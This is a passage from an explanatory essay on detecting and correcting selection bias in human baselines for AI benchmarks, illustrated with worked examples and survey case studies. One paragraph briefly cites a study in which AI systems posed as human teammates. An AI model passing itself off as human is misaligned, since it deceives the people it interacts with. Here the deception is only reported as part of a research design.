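Benchmark builders also filter in the opposite direction, by dropping tasks that existing models can solve. Kwa and colleagues warn that this biases comparisons with people. Their examples of benchmarks built this way are HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions). To avoid this bias, they wrote all 71 of their own short tasks before seeing how any model did on them.

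Suppose a model solves 90% of one half of a pool and 30% of the other, while people solve 60% of both. The model and the people are tied at 60%. The builder runs the model once and keeps only the tasks it fails, which are 10% of the first half and 70% of the second. Now 87.5% of the tasks come from the half that the model finds hard. On a second attempt, it would score

0.125 × 90% + 0.875 × 30% = 37.5%

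People still score 60%, so they appear to be 22.5 points ahead. If the builder reports the model's first attempt instead, the model scores zero, because the filter kept only tasks it failed on that attempt, and the human lead is 60 points. The bias would be smaller if people struggled with the same tasks as the model, because the filter would then lower their score too.

This kind of filter helps find weaknesses and make a test that the next models won't immediately solve, but it can also exaggerate progress. A new model that solved 60% of both halves would be no better on average than the old one, yet its 60% on the filtered test would look like a gain of 22.5 points. This effect can't explain much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, because all the leading models scored under 1% at launch, not just one that the builders might have filtered against.

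## How can selection bias in a human baseline be detected?

The scores in a human baseline come only from people who took part, so the scores alone can't show whether selection has distorted them. A reader who suspects bias has to trace how those people got into the data, then compare them with evidence from outside the baseline.

### Follow the people through the study

Reports of medical trials usually include a participant flow diagram, which shows how many people were at each stage and why others left. Reports of human baselines can include one too. Here is how it might look for an imaginary study of accountants.

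| Stage | People | Who is missing, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 20,000 | |
| Invited | 2,000 | 18,000 were not on the mailing list |
| Agreed | 300 | 1,700 refused or didn't reply |
| Enrolled | 180 | 120 failed a qualification test |
| Finished | 120 | 60 gave up |
| Analysed | 108 | 12 failed attention checks |

The researchers could truthfully report that they analysed 90% of completed tests. They would also have analysed only 5% of the people they invited.

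How much a loss matters depends on its size and on how the missing people would have scored. If a share q of the people leave at some stage, the average changes by

change = q × (average of those who stay − average of those who leave)

This is the covariance formula applied to a single stage. The qualification test removed 40% of those who had agreed. If the people removed would have scored 20 points lower than those who passed, the test raised the average by 8 points. With the same gap, the attention checks would raise it by only 2. The 85% who refused or didn't reply are the biggest worry, because a gap of just 5 points would shift the average by more than 4, and nobody knows in which direction.

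A reader can use participant counts to estimate how much exclusions could shift an average. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a study of AI systems posing as human teammates, reports that 1,047 people entered and that the main analyses covered 905. If the average scores of those 905 and the 142 left out differed by 10 points, the exclusions would shift the overall average by 1.4 points. The analysis of how well people spotted the AI teammates left out another 34, because the names they gave in a questionnaire didn't match the display names from the discussion. People who mix up names may also be worse at spotting an AI, but 34 out of 905 is too few to matter much.

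The reasons for leaving can be more informative than the totals. Paskov and colleagues had to approach 53 experts to get their 16 interviews. Only one person from industry responded despite several attempts, probably because of limits on what company researchers may disclose. (They give the participation rate as 32%, which would be 17 people out of 53. Readers can only catch slips like this when a paper includes the counts.)

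The top of the diagram is often blank. The trials those experts discussed recruited mainly through partner organisations, social media and targeted outreach. Researchers who advertise online can't count the suitable people who saw the advertisement and scrolled past.

### Why a large sample is no reassurance

More participants don't remove selection bias. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, measures the damage with an effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. A random sample of m people typically misses the population average by about σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the results. By Meng's error formula, a selected sample misses it by ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ. Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and ρ is the correlation between inclusion and result. Setting the two errors equal and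 solving for m gives

effective sample size ≈ [f / (1 − f)] / ρ²

Suppose ρ is 0.05 and 10,000 members of a profession of one million take part, so f is 0.01. The effective sample size is (0.01/0.99)/0.0025, or about 4, so the 10,000 volunteers are about as informative as four people picked at random.

A correlation (ρ) as small as 0.05 between volunteering and being able to pass the test causes a large bias when only 1% of people take part. If half the profession would pass, those who would pass are then three times as likely to volunteer as those who would not, and the measured pass rate is 75% instead of 50%. Even if those who would pass are only about 10% more likely to volunteer, which makes ρ 0.005, the measured pass rate is 52.5% and the effective sample size is about 400.

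Since few people have a feel for ρ, it may be easier to start from the bias itself:

effective sample size ≈ (σ / bias)²

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a baseline that is 5 points off is as accurate as the average score of four randomly chosen people, and one that is 1 point off is as accurate as the average of 100.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three surveys from 2021 with official counts of adults who had received a first dose. The largest, of Facebook users, collected about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May its estimate was 70%, while the official figure was 53%, according to Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 percentage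 points too high. The Facebook survey's margin of error was too small to see on a graph, but its effective sample size in April was below 10.

The third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 responses per round. Ipsos recruited its panel by writing to a random sample of postal addresses, and it lent tablets and internet access to people who had none. The survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Small surveys aren't automatically better, though, as two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues looked at missed the official figure.

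### Checks against outside information

Bradley and colleagues could check survey answers against the official vaccination count. Researchers who collect a human baseline can also include questions whose answers are known for the whole population. They might ask accountants whether they passed their licensing exam at the first attempt, if the regulator publishes the rate. If 80% of the participants did and only 55% of the profession did, the sample is probably stronger than the profession as a whole. For a baseline of adults in general, they could include items from a national skills survey that used a random sample and compare the scores.

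A mismatch with the official figure doesn't prove selection bias, since people may misremember or lie, and the figure itself may be wrong. (Bradley and colleagues calculate that a 5% error in the official count would put the Facebook survey's error anywhere from 14 to 20 points.) A sample can also match the official vaccination rate and still be much better at accounting than the population it is meant to represent, so the added questions should be as close as possible to the task.

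Comparing participants with the population on known traits, such as age, education and experience, takes less work because researchers usually collect this information anyway. The comparison often reveals differences. *Barriers to vaccine acceptance in the adult population of mainland Finland, 2021* used a survey that 2,081 of 10,105 invited people answered. Young people and those with less education were under-represented, although the share of women was similar among respondents (52%) and in the population (50%). In the Facebook survey, 21% of the weighted sample had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults.

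A sample can match the population on every recorded trait and still differ on an unrecorded one that affects the results. The Census Bureau adjusted its survey for education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still more than 10 percentage points too high in late May. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults as the standard baseline, but such a sample could likewise consist mostly of people who enjoy tests.

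Researchers can also compare people who agreed immediately with people who needed several reminders, on the theory that reluctant participants resemble those who never agreed. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 accountants to take a test. The 200 who accept at once average 72%, and the 100 who accept after a third reminder average 64%. The other 700 might then average less than 64%, and the sample's overall 69% is probably too high. Equal scores from early and late participants would be only weak evidence against bias, because the late ones may have been on holiday rather than reluctant, and people who refuse every reminder may be unlike either group. Reluctant participants may also try less hard, which would lower their scores even if they were just as able.

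Varying the pay is a more controlled version of the same idea. Suppose researchers randomly offer some accountants $50 and others $150. At $50, 10% accept and average 60%. At $150, 25% accept and average 66%. If everyone who would accept the lower offer would also accept the higher one, the extra 15% must average

(0.25 × 66% − 0.10 × 60%) / 0.15 = 70%

Suppose researchers offer one group a low fee and another $150 to take the same test, and the $150 group scores higher. The low fee may have kept better performers away, or the higher pay may have made the same people work harder. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by raising everyone's pay to $150 after they agree to take part but before they start, so that both groups work for the same amount. This check still can't show how people who would refuse at any fee would have scored.

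Comparing recruitment sources can show where a bias came from. When Bradley and colleagues weighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey by age and gender alone, much as the Facebook survey did, its vaccination estimate was 2 points too high, while Facebook's was 11 points too high. Most of that difference must therefore have come from how the two surveys found their respondents. Even small groups can matter, since dropping just 21 Axios-Ipsos respondents who had no internet access of their own raised the estimate by half a point. METR's second trial allows a similar comparison between returning and new developers. AI seemed to save the returning developers more time, although the confidence intervals overlap.

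Sources that agree may share a bias. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for vaccination. In 29 of them the error was too large to be chance, and 24 of those 29 overestimated vaccination. Even when sources disagree, all of them may be wrong. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India a large survey overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average and a smaller one by 14. Choosing the smaller survey would have reduced the error but still left a large one.

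A difference in scores between participant sources may also come from the test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave questions about images to 100 people online and 20 in a laboratory. Both groups did best when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. This agreement supports the finding that test conditions affect scores, but it doesn't show that either group is typical of adults. The laboratory group also had a calibrated monitor and a chin rest, so any difference in scores between the groups might come from the equipment rather than the people. On one benchmark, V\*, the published human score was about 99%, while the online participants averaged 61% at best. Recruitment may not explain the whole gap, because some details in the images may have been too small to see on the participants' screens.

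### Causal diagrams and false trade-offs

Drawing a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, helps researchers decide which traits to check. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) uses such diagrams to show that many biases with different names have the same structure. In each, researchers look only at people who share a characteristic that is a common effect of two other things. This common effect, where two arrows meet, is called a collider. The invasive test in the ECG study is an example.

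One of their examples involves a gene variant and smoking, which both cause heart disease but are otherwise unrelated. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, because something else must have caused their disease. A study of heart patients alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the variant protects people from smoking. Joseph Berkson had pointed out the same problem with hospital patients in 1946. Two unrelated diseases can appear related among these patients if both diseases put people in hospital.

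A crowdwork platform can create the same illusion. Suppose half of all people are skilled at a task, half are careful, and the two traits are independent. The platform admits anyone with at least one of the traits.

| Group | Share of population | Admitted? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and careful | 25% | Yes | 80% |
| Careful only | 25% | Yes | 60% |
| Skilled only | 25% | Yes | 40% |
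| Neither | 25% | No | 20% |

The diagram has arrows from skill and care to both admission and success. Everyone admitted without skill is careful, but only half of those admitted with skill are. Skilled workers therefore look less careful than unskilled ones, although skill and care are unrelated in the population.

Skill adds 20 points to a person's success rate, but on the platform skilled and unskilled workers both average 60% (for skilled workers, this is halfway between 80% and 40%). A researcher would wrongly conclude that skill makes no difference and that there is no point in recruiting for it. Comparing only the careful workers shows the 20-point difference, 80% against 60%, but that requires measuring how careful each worker is.

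The illusion can also mislead a researcher who checks known traits. Two thirds of the platform's workers are skilled, compared with half of the population. The researcher might dismiss this imbalance because skilled and unskilled workers on the platform both average 60%, so skill doesn't seem to affect scores. But the population averages 50%, so the baseline is 10 points too high. Adjusting the share of skilled workers to 50% wouldn't help, because the average would still be 60%. An imbalance in a trait can therefore matter even if the trait doesn't predict scores within the sample.

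A reader can list the factors that affect whether someone ends up in the data, such as free time, pay, confidence, or a qualification test, and consider which of them also affect the score. This depends on knowing how recruitment worked, because a causal diagram that omits one of these effects can look correct even though the baseline is biased.

### What guidance asks researchers to report

Most of these checks depend on information that only the researchers have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that they report much of it. They should define what they mean by "screened", "enrolled", "completed" and "analysed", and report every exclusion with counts and reasons. They should also set their exclusion rules in advance, repeat the analysis with the excluded people put back, and interview people who withdraw. The guidelines are for trials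 that compare people with and without AI, but none of these recommendations is specific to trials.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has two levels of reporting for human baselines. Developers meet the minimum by reporting the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, they must also describe recruitment, including anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing all the experts from one research group. A separate item covers how developers motivated participants to do well and how long participants actually spent on a typical question.

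These criteria don't cover how many people the developers approached or how many dropped out. *STREAM* includes a model answer about 15 biologists recruited through an existing network, referrals and messages to authors of papers. The answer states that 13 of the 15 were based in the United States, but not how many people declined. A developer could therefore get full credit even if readers can't tell who refused.

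Many reports don't meet even this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with *STREAM* and found that the reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks that test AI systems with questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and 21 gave both.

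Kang and colleagues point out that this is a gap in documentation, and the studies themselves may have been careful. Someone may still have the missing counts, so it is worth asking for them, as ErnestScribbler did with METR.

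## How far can selection bias be corrected?

Researchers can sometimes correct selection bias by calculation after collecting the data. In the first worked example, specialists succeed 90% of the time and generalists 50%. Specialists volunteer more often, so the volunteers average 74%, compared with 58% for the whole profession.

### Reweighting the volunteers

Post-stratification replaces the sample's mix of groups with the population's. If the professional register shows that 20% of members are specialists, the corrected estimate is

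0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

Inverse probability weighting gets the same answer by making each volunteer stand for several members. The number is 1 divided by that person's probability of volunteering. Specialists volunteered at a rate of 30%, so each one counts as 3.3 people. Generalists volunteered at a rate of 5%, so each one counts as 20. The 600 specialists then stand for 2,000 members and the 400 generalists for 8,000, which matches the register. This method is more convenient when many traits matter, because researchers can fit a model that predicts participation from all of them at once. (The Begg and Greenes correction for patients who had no biopsy works in much the same way.)

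Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because most of the weight now falls on the 400 generalists. If each volunteer makes one attempt, the 95% margin of error grows from 2.7 points to about 4.

Both methods require data on every trait that affects volunteering and success, and on how common each trait is in the population. They also require volunteers from every group. If no generalists had volunteered, there would be no success rate to multiply by 0.8. If only three had, each one's success or failure would move the estimate by 27 percentage points.

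Now suppose that the better generalists are keener to take part. Those who volunteer succeed 60% of the time, while generalists as a whole still succeed 50% of the time. The sample averages 78%, and reweighting gives

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

This removes 12 of the 20 points of bias and leaves 8. A model that scores 65% would seem slightly worse than the profession when it is 7 points better.

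Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the people who didn't take part would have done as well as those who did. Horowitz and Manski (1995) emphasise in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* that the available data can't be used to test this assumption.

We can at least work out what the weights imply about the missing people and check whether that is plausible. Horowitz and Manski did this for an American survey in which 78.0% of respondents had jobs and the survey's weights raised the estimate to 79.6%. Since 18.4% of the sample hadn't responded, the weighted estimate could only be right if 86.7% of the nonrespondents had jobs, but other research had found lower employment among people who dropped out. The weights were meant for a larger version of the data, though researchers often used them this way. In the example with keen generalists, the reweighted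 66% implies that the 9,000 non-volunteers average about 65%, but their true average is 56%.

A survey can be badly biased even if weighting hardly changes its result. Horowitz and Manski show that weights have no effect when the traits they are based on are unrelated to the outcome among respondents.

### Weighting in real surveys

Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested a range of weighting methods on online surveys that people had chosen to join and compared the results with 24 benchmarks. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting and never fell below 6, even with 8,000 interviews, so the best method removed only about 30% of the bias. The choice of traits used for weighting seems to matter. In Pew's earlier comparison of nine such samples, the one with the lowest average error was weighted on internet use, voter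 registration and political views as well as demographics.

A Norwegian survey provides an even better test, because government records contained the true figures for everyone invited, including those who never replied. In spring 2020, Statistics Norway drew a random sample of 10,000 adults and asked about their work during the Covid-19 lockdown (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021, *Selection in Surveys*). About 47% of those invited online completed the survey. To encourage participation, the agency randomly varied the chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110.

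In the group with the best chances, participants were 10.8 percentage points more likely than the population to have had a job before the lockdown. Weighting by age, sex, immigration status and schooling left substantial bias and made some estimates worse. For example, it increased the overestimate of the share of people who lost their jobs from 2.1 to 4.6 points. Dutz and colleagues tried many other adjustments for recorded traits, including machine learning, with similar results.

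These surveys measured employment and opinions rather than test scores, but a human baseline is likely to have the same problem, because age and schooling are poor predictors of how good someone is at a particular task.

### Bounds that need no assumption

When researchers don't know why people took part, they can still calculate the range of possible answers. The economist Charles Manski popularised these worst-case bounds. In the original example, 10% of the profession took part and averaged 74%, so

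profession's mean = 0.1 × 74% + 0.9 × (non-volunteers' mean)

The profession's mean could be anywhere from 7.4%, if every non-volunteer would have failed, to 97.4%, if they would all have succeeded. This range is 90 points wide because 90% of the profession did not volunteer, and more volunteers would narrow it only by reducing that percentage.

Worst-case bounds are more informative when few people are missing. In the American employment survey, the bounds on the employment rate were 63.6% and 82.1%. But a typical human baseline includes only a tiny fraction of its target population, so its bounds are close to 0% and 100%.

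Assumptions can narrow the range of possible values. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) illustrates this with a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from summer 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses, a response rate of 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden. Dominitz and Manski calculate a total margin of error, which combines chance error with the largest bias that the assumptions allow.

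| Assumption about people who didn't respond | Estimate for Trump | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Same preferences as respondents (conventional margin) | 54.4% | ±2.5 |
| None | 50.1% | ±49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% prefer Trump | 50.1% | ±19.7 |
| Up to 10 points less favourable to Trump than respondents | 49.5% | ±5.1 |

The last assumption makes the poll informative again, but it also changes which candidate is ahead.

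The same approach works for the profession. If we assume that non-volunteers would score within 20 points of the volunteers, the profession's mean is between 56% and 92%. If we are also confident that volunteers are better than average, the upper limit falls to 74%. Both ranges include the true mean of 58%. Assuming a gap of at most 10 points narrows the first range to between 65% and 83%, which excludes the true mean.

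### Tipping points

Often we don't need to know the profession's exact score, only whether it is above or below a model's. A tipping-point analysis asks how different the missing people would have to be to reverse the comparison. For a model that scores 65%, the tipping point x satisfies

0.1 × 74% + 0.9 × x = 65%, so x = 64%

The profession as a whole would score lower than the model only if the non-volunteers averaged less than 64%, which is 10 points below the volunteers. That is easy to believe if specialists were much more willing to volunteer. If the model had scored 97%, the profession could score higher only if the non-volunteers averaged more than 99.6%, which is hard to believe.

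As the share of people tested shrinks, the tipping point approaches the model's score. If the volunteers were 1% of the profession, the tipping point would be 64.9%. For most benchmarks, then, the average score of the people tested has almost no direct effect on the comparison and matters mainly as evidence of how everyone else would do.

Another tipping-point analysis is the calculation that the IIHS researchers would have to be wrong about 45% of the Waymo incidents they judged not reportable. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* gives a medical example. Among people who let researchers link their survey answers to insurance records, smokers were less likely to have had an examination of the lower bowel. Selective consent could have reversed this association only if smoking and having had the examination each cut the odds of consenting by at least 63%, which the paper considers unlikely.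 The full data set, which was also available, showed an association in the same direction, with an odds ratio of 0.69, compared with 0.76 among those who consented.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman's selection model gives a single corrected estimate even if nobody recorded the traits that made people take part. It assumes that each person has an unseen willingness to participate and joins if it exceeds some threshold. It also assumes that willingness and test results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The average among participants is then

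participants' mean = population mean + ρ × σ × φ(c) / Φ(c)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results, Φ(c) is the share of people who take part, and φ is the normal density. The last fraction measures how much more willing the participants are than the average person. It is 1.76 if 10% of people take part, 1.27 if 25% do, and zero if everyone does.

To estimate ρ × σ reliably, researchers need something that changes participation without changing the results, such as randomly assigned pay. In the earlier example of accountants who received random offers of $50 or $150, the higher offer raised participation from 10% to 25% and the average score from 60% to 66%. The 6-point rise, divided by the change in the fraction from 1.76 to 1.27, gives a ρ × σ of about −12.4. The estimate for the whole profession is therefore

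60% + 12.4 × 1.76 = 82%

This estimate is far above both measured averages. The extra money attracted better accountants, and the model extrapolates from that to make the 75% who accepted neither offer better still. But those people might never have opened the email, or might have known they would do badly.

Dutz and colleagues found this kind of error in Norway. People who took part only because of the better incentives were more likely to have had jobs than those who would have taken part anyway. Heckman's model extended that trend to everyone else and estimated employment before the lockdown at 83%, when the true figure was 57%. Worst-case bounds contained the true figure but were wide, at 30% to 83%. Narrower bounds, which assumed only that non-participants differed from participants in the direction the incentives suggested, excluded the true value for all six outcomes tested.

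The trend reversed because there were two kinds of non-participants, who differed from participants in opposite directions. Some had seen the invitation and thought the incentive too small, while others had probably never seen it. Dutz and colleagues built a model that uses both the incentives and the timing of reminders to separate the two groups, and its estimates were closer to the truth. Few human baseline studies record enough about recruitment to fit such a model.

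### How strong would an unrecorded trait have to be?

Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, calculate the most bias that an unrecorded trait could cause. Their method was designed for comparing the risk of disease in two groups. For each group, the bias can't exceed a factor of

(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

where a is the largest ratio between the risks of people with different values of the trait, and b measures how much the trait's frequency differs between people inside and outside the study. The two groups' factors multiply.

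A Brazilian study linked Zika infection in pregnancy to microcephaly (an abnormally small head) in the baby. The odds ratio was 73.1, but the study left out pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Suppose that access to medical care changed the risk of microcephaly by a factor of two among both infected and uninfected women, and that the frequency of access differed between included and excluded pregnancies by a factor of 1.7 among infected women and 1.5 among uninfected women. The selection bias would then be at most a factor of 1.51, leaving an odds ratio of at least 48.4. For selection bias to explain the whole association, all four ratios would have to be about 16.6, or some would have to be larger if others were smaller.

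In a human baseline, only the people are selected, so one factor is enough to bound the bias. In the original example, specialists are 1.8 times as likely to succeed as generalists, and they are 3.9 times as common among volunteers (60%) as among non-volunteers (15.6%). These ratios give a factor of 1.49. Dividing the volunteers' mean of 74% by 1.49 shows that the profession's true mean is at least about 50%. The actual mean is higher, at 58%, because the formula gives the maximum bias.

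We can also find how strong the trait must be to erase the volunteers' lead over a model that scores 65%. With R = 74/65 = 1.14, and a equal to b, the answer is

R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.54

A trait that made success 1.54 times as likely, and was 1.54 times as common among volunteers, could be enough to explain the human lead. Experience in the subject could easily have an effect that large, so the lead is fragile.

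This method assumes that among people with the same value of the trait, taking part is unrelated to success. If several traits matter, a and b have to describe all of them together. The values can then be difficult to interpret and specify, according to *SelectionBias* (2023), which describes software for these calculations. The method also works only for yes-or-no outcomes (*Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias*), so it suits a single test question better than an essay mark.

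### Applying a result to another population

Sometimes the target population is one that nobody sampled. Suppose researchers have measured the success rates of specialists and generalists in one country and want a baseline for another country, where 40% of the profession are specialists. Transporting the result means applying the new mix to the old rates:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%

The arithmetic is the same as in post-stratification, but it requires the stronger assumption that specialists in the second country are as good as those in the first, even though their training and exams may differ. A small test in the second country would help check this. If 50 specialists there average about 90%, the estimate becomes more credible, although those 50 could be a selected group too.

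To find out which assumptions they need, researchers can describe the study they would run with unlimited money and cooperation, then list how the real one differs. Epidemiologists do something similar when they describe a "target trial" before analysing medical records. For a baseline of accountants, the list might look like this.

| | Ideal study | Available study | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
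| People | Random members of the profession, all of whom take part | Volunteers from a mailing list | Weights and tipping points |
| Cases | Random jobs from the past year | Textbook exercises | A second test on real files |
| Time | As long as the job takes | Eight hours | Treating unfinished attempts as censored |
| Tools | Whatever the person normally uses | A bare laptop | Lending people their usual software |

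Only the first row concerns the choice of people. Weighting by age or experience would not correct for textbook exercises. It is also better to make the list before recruiting anyone, while researchers can still change the design.

### A baseline for the whole world

Romero and colleagues try to use results from existing tests to estimate how the world population would perform. They collected text-only questions with known human success rates from five sources.

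| Source | People tested | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-old students in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | Children aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
| ICAR, a set of reasoning tests | Several samples, including one of nearly 97,000 people, about 75% of them in the United States | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults from a cohort aged 40–69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and Britain | 401 |

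Romero and colleagues then gave a language model each question, a description of the people tested and their success rate, and asked it to estimate the percentage of people worldwide who would answer correctly in 2025. The estimate had to allow for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. For example, 19% of students correctly answered a PISA question on calculating a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The model has to estimate how much lower or higher that figure would be for the whole world population, which includes both toddlers and retired engineers. They used five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3.1, and worded each prompt in 27 ways.

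They put the estimates on a logarithmic scale of difficulty:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the estimated share of the world's population that would succeed. If the base B is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1 and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. The aim is to make levels comparable across abilities, so that level 3 in reasoning is as rare among people as level 3 in knowledge.

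Under an existing set of guidelines, questions were rated from 0 to 5 on 18 abilities and kinds of demand, on the rough assumption that each level was ten times as hard as the one below. To test this, Romero and colleagues grouped questions by their most demanding ability and compared the ratings with the estimated success rates. In the fitted results, each extra level cut the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32 for volume of work, 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. Some of the fits were poor. For social cognition, questions rated as harder tended to have higher estimated success rates, probably because there were few examples at the higher levels.

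Nobody knows the world population's true success rates, so Romero and colleagues tested the method within their samples. They gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women, younger people or people from one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for the whole sample. The simplest alternative to the models' estimates is to use the subgroup's rate unchanged.

| Test | Average error of the five models | Average error of the unchanged subgroup rate |
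|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points |

On ICAR, the language models removed between 37% and 56% of the error. On TIMSS, two models did slightly better than no adjustment and three did worse. The models were also worse at ranking the TIMSS questions by difficulty. Their estimates had correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, compared with an average of 0.83 for the unchanged rates. (The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same countries, so the comparison is rough.)

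Even the good ICAR result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each subgroup was part of the sample that the models had to predict. Women made up 66% of the main ICAR sample, so if men and women differed by 10 points on some question, the women's rate would be only 3.4 points from the overall one. Extrapolating from PISA students to the whole world is a much bigger step, because most people aren't in school and the data contain hardly any adults who never went. A model that predicts Americans very well from American women could still be badly wrong about elderly farmers in Ethiopia.

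The TIMSS results suggest that this is a real problem. Romero and colleagues divided the countries into two clusters. In one, which included the United States, England and Australia, the models' estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results. In the other, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02. Romero and colleagues argue that the method gets predictably worse as cultures become more distant from its training data. But the populations it handles worst also have the fewest good samples, so they most need a correction.

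The models' world estimates also differed from each other. On PISA questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the students' actual results by an average of 13 points and GPT-4.1's by 33, so the two sets of estimates must have been at least about 20 points apart on average. There is no way to tell which set was closer to the truth.

The method requires few resources and could help sort questions into rough levels of difficulty for populations similar to those already tested. The evidence doesn't support using its estimated world success rates as a human baseline. Newer language models may make better estimates, but checking them would still require test results from the people missing from the current data.

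### A more cautious use of language models

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) uses language models to narrow worst-case bounds instead of replacing the missing people. The paper applies this method to customer service, where many customers leave no rating but the company has a transcript of every conversation. A language model reads each transcript and estimates how satisfied the customer was. The estimates can be inaccurate, as long as they are unrelated to whether customers left a rating, among customers who were equally satisfied and alike in other recorded ways.

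A similar method could work for a baseline if researchers had samples of everyone's past work. Suppose 10% of accountants take a pass-or-fail test and 74% of them pass. A language model gives a high rating to the past work of 80% of those who passed and 30% of those who failed. It gives a high rating to 50% of the accountants who refused the test. If the ratings relate to ability in the same way for both groups, the share p of refusers who would have passed satisfies

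0.8 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 40%

The whole profession's pass rate is then 0.1 × 74% + 0.9 × 40%, or about 43%. If there were more possible scores than ratings, the method would usually give a range rather than a single number. In tests on real customer conversations with simulated gaps, Chen and colleagues got ranges about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds.

The assumption could fail here too. If the language model gives higher ratings for neat presentation, and neat people are more likely to volunteer, the ratings will mean something different for refusers. But this method uses information about the actual people who are missing, whereas Romero and colleagues rely on what a language model has learned about people in general.

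### Collecting better data

*Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* recommends designing studies to reduce selection, and using statistical methods when that isn't feasible. The same order makes sense for human baselines. If 100 randomly chosen members of the profession all took part and made one attempt each, their average would typically miss the true average by about 5 points. In the example with keen generalists, the average for the 1,000 volunteers was still off by 8 points after reweighting.

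A random sample of invitations isn't enough, though. The Norwegian survey used one and still had large errors because half the people didn't respond. The most useful next step is to follow up a random sample of those who refused. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 accountants at random and 100 take part, averaging 74%. They then choose 90 of the 900 refusers at random, visit them and offer much more money. Of these, 60 agree and average 57%. They represent 60% of the profession, so people who refused even the visit represent 30%. Ignoring chance error, the profession's mean is at least

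0.1 × 74% + 0.6 × 57% = 41.6%

and at most 71.6%. Sixty extra people have reduced the worst-case range from 90 points to 30. Sixty extra volunteers from the mailing list would have reduced it hardly at all.

Higher pay alone can increase the bias. In a Norwegian survey, participants offered no incentive had earned 18% more than the population before the lockdown, and those offered the best incentives had earned 30% more. Reminders shifted the mix of participants the other way. Researchers should therefore vary both pay and reminders and compare the results, instead of treating a higher response rate as proof of a better sample.

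A bonus for correct answers makes people try harder, which matters when the baseline is meant to measure what they can do. But an invitation that mentions the bonus will appeal most to people who expect to earn it. Researchers can offer a fixed fee in the invitation and announce the bonus once people have agreed to take part.

Finally, researchers can report several reference groups side by side so that readers can choose the one that fits their purpose. The original example gives these results for a model that scores 65%.

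| Reference group | Success rate | Model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 90% | 25 points behind |
| Generalists | 50% | 15 points ahead |
| Whole profession | 58% | 7 points ahead |

A firm whose staff are half specialists and half generalists can work out that its baseline is 70%, which is 5 points above the model. But separate figures don't correct for selection within a group. If only the better generalists had volunteered, their row would show 60% instead of 50%, and the firm's baseline would be 5 points too high. Researchers with a limited follow-up budget should spend most of it on the generalists, since they make up 80% of the profession and are the least likely to volunteer.
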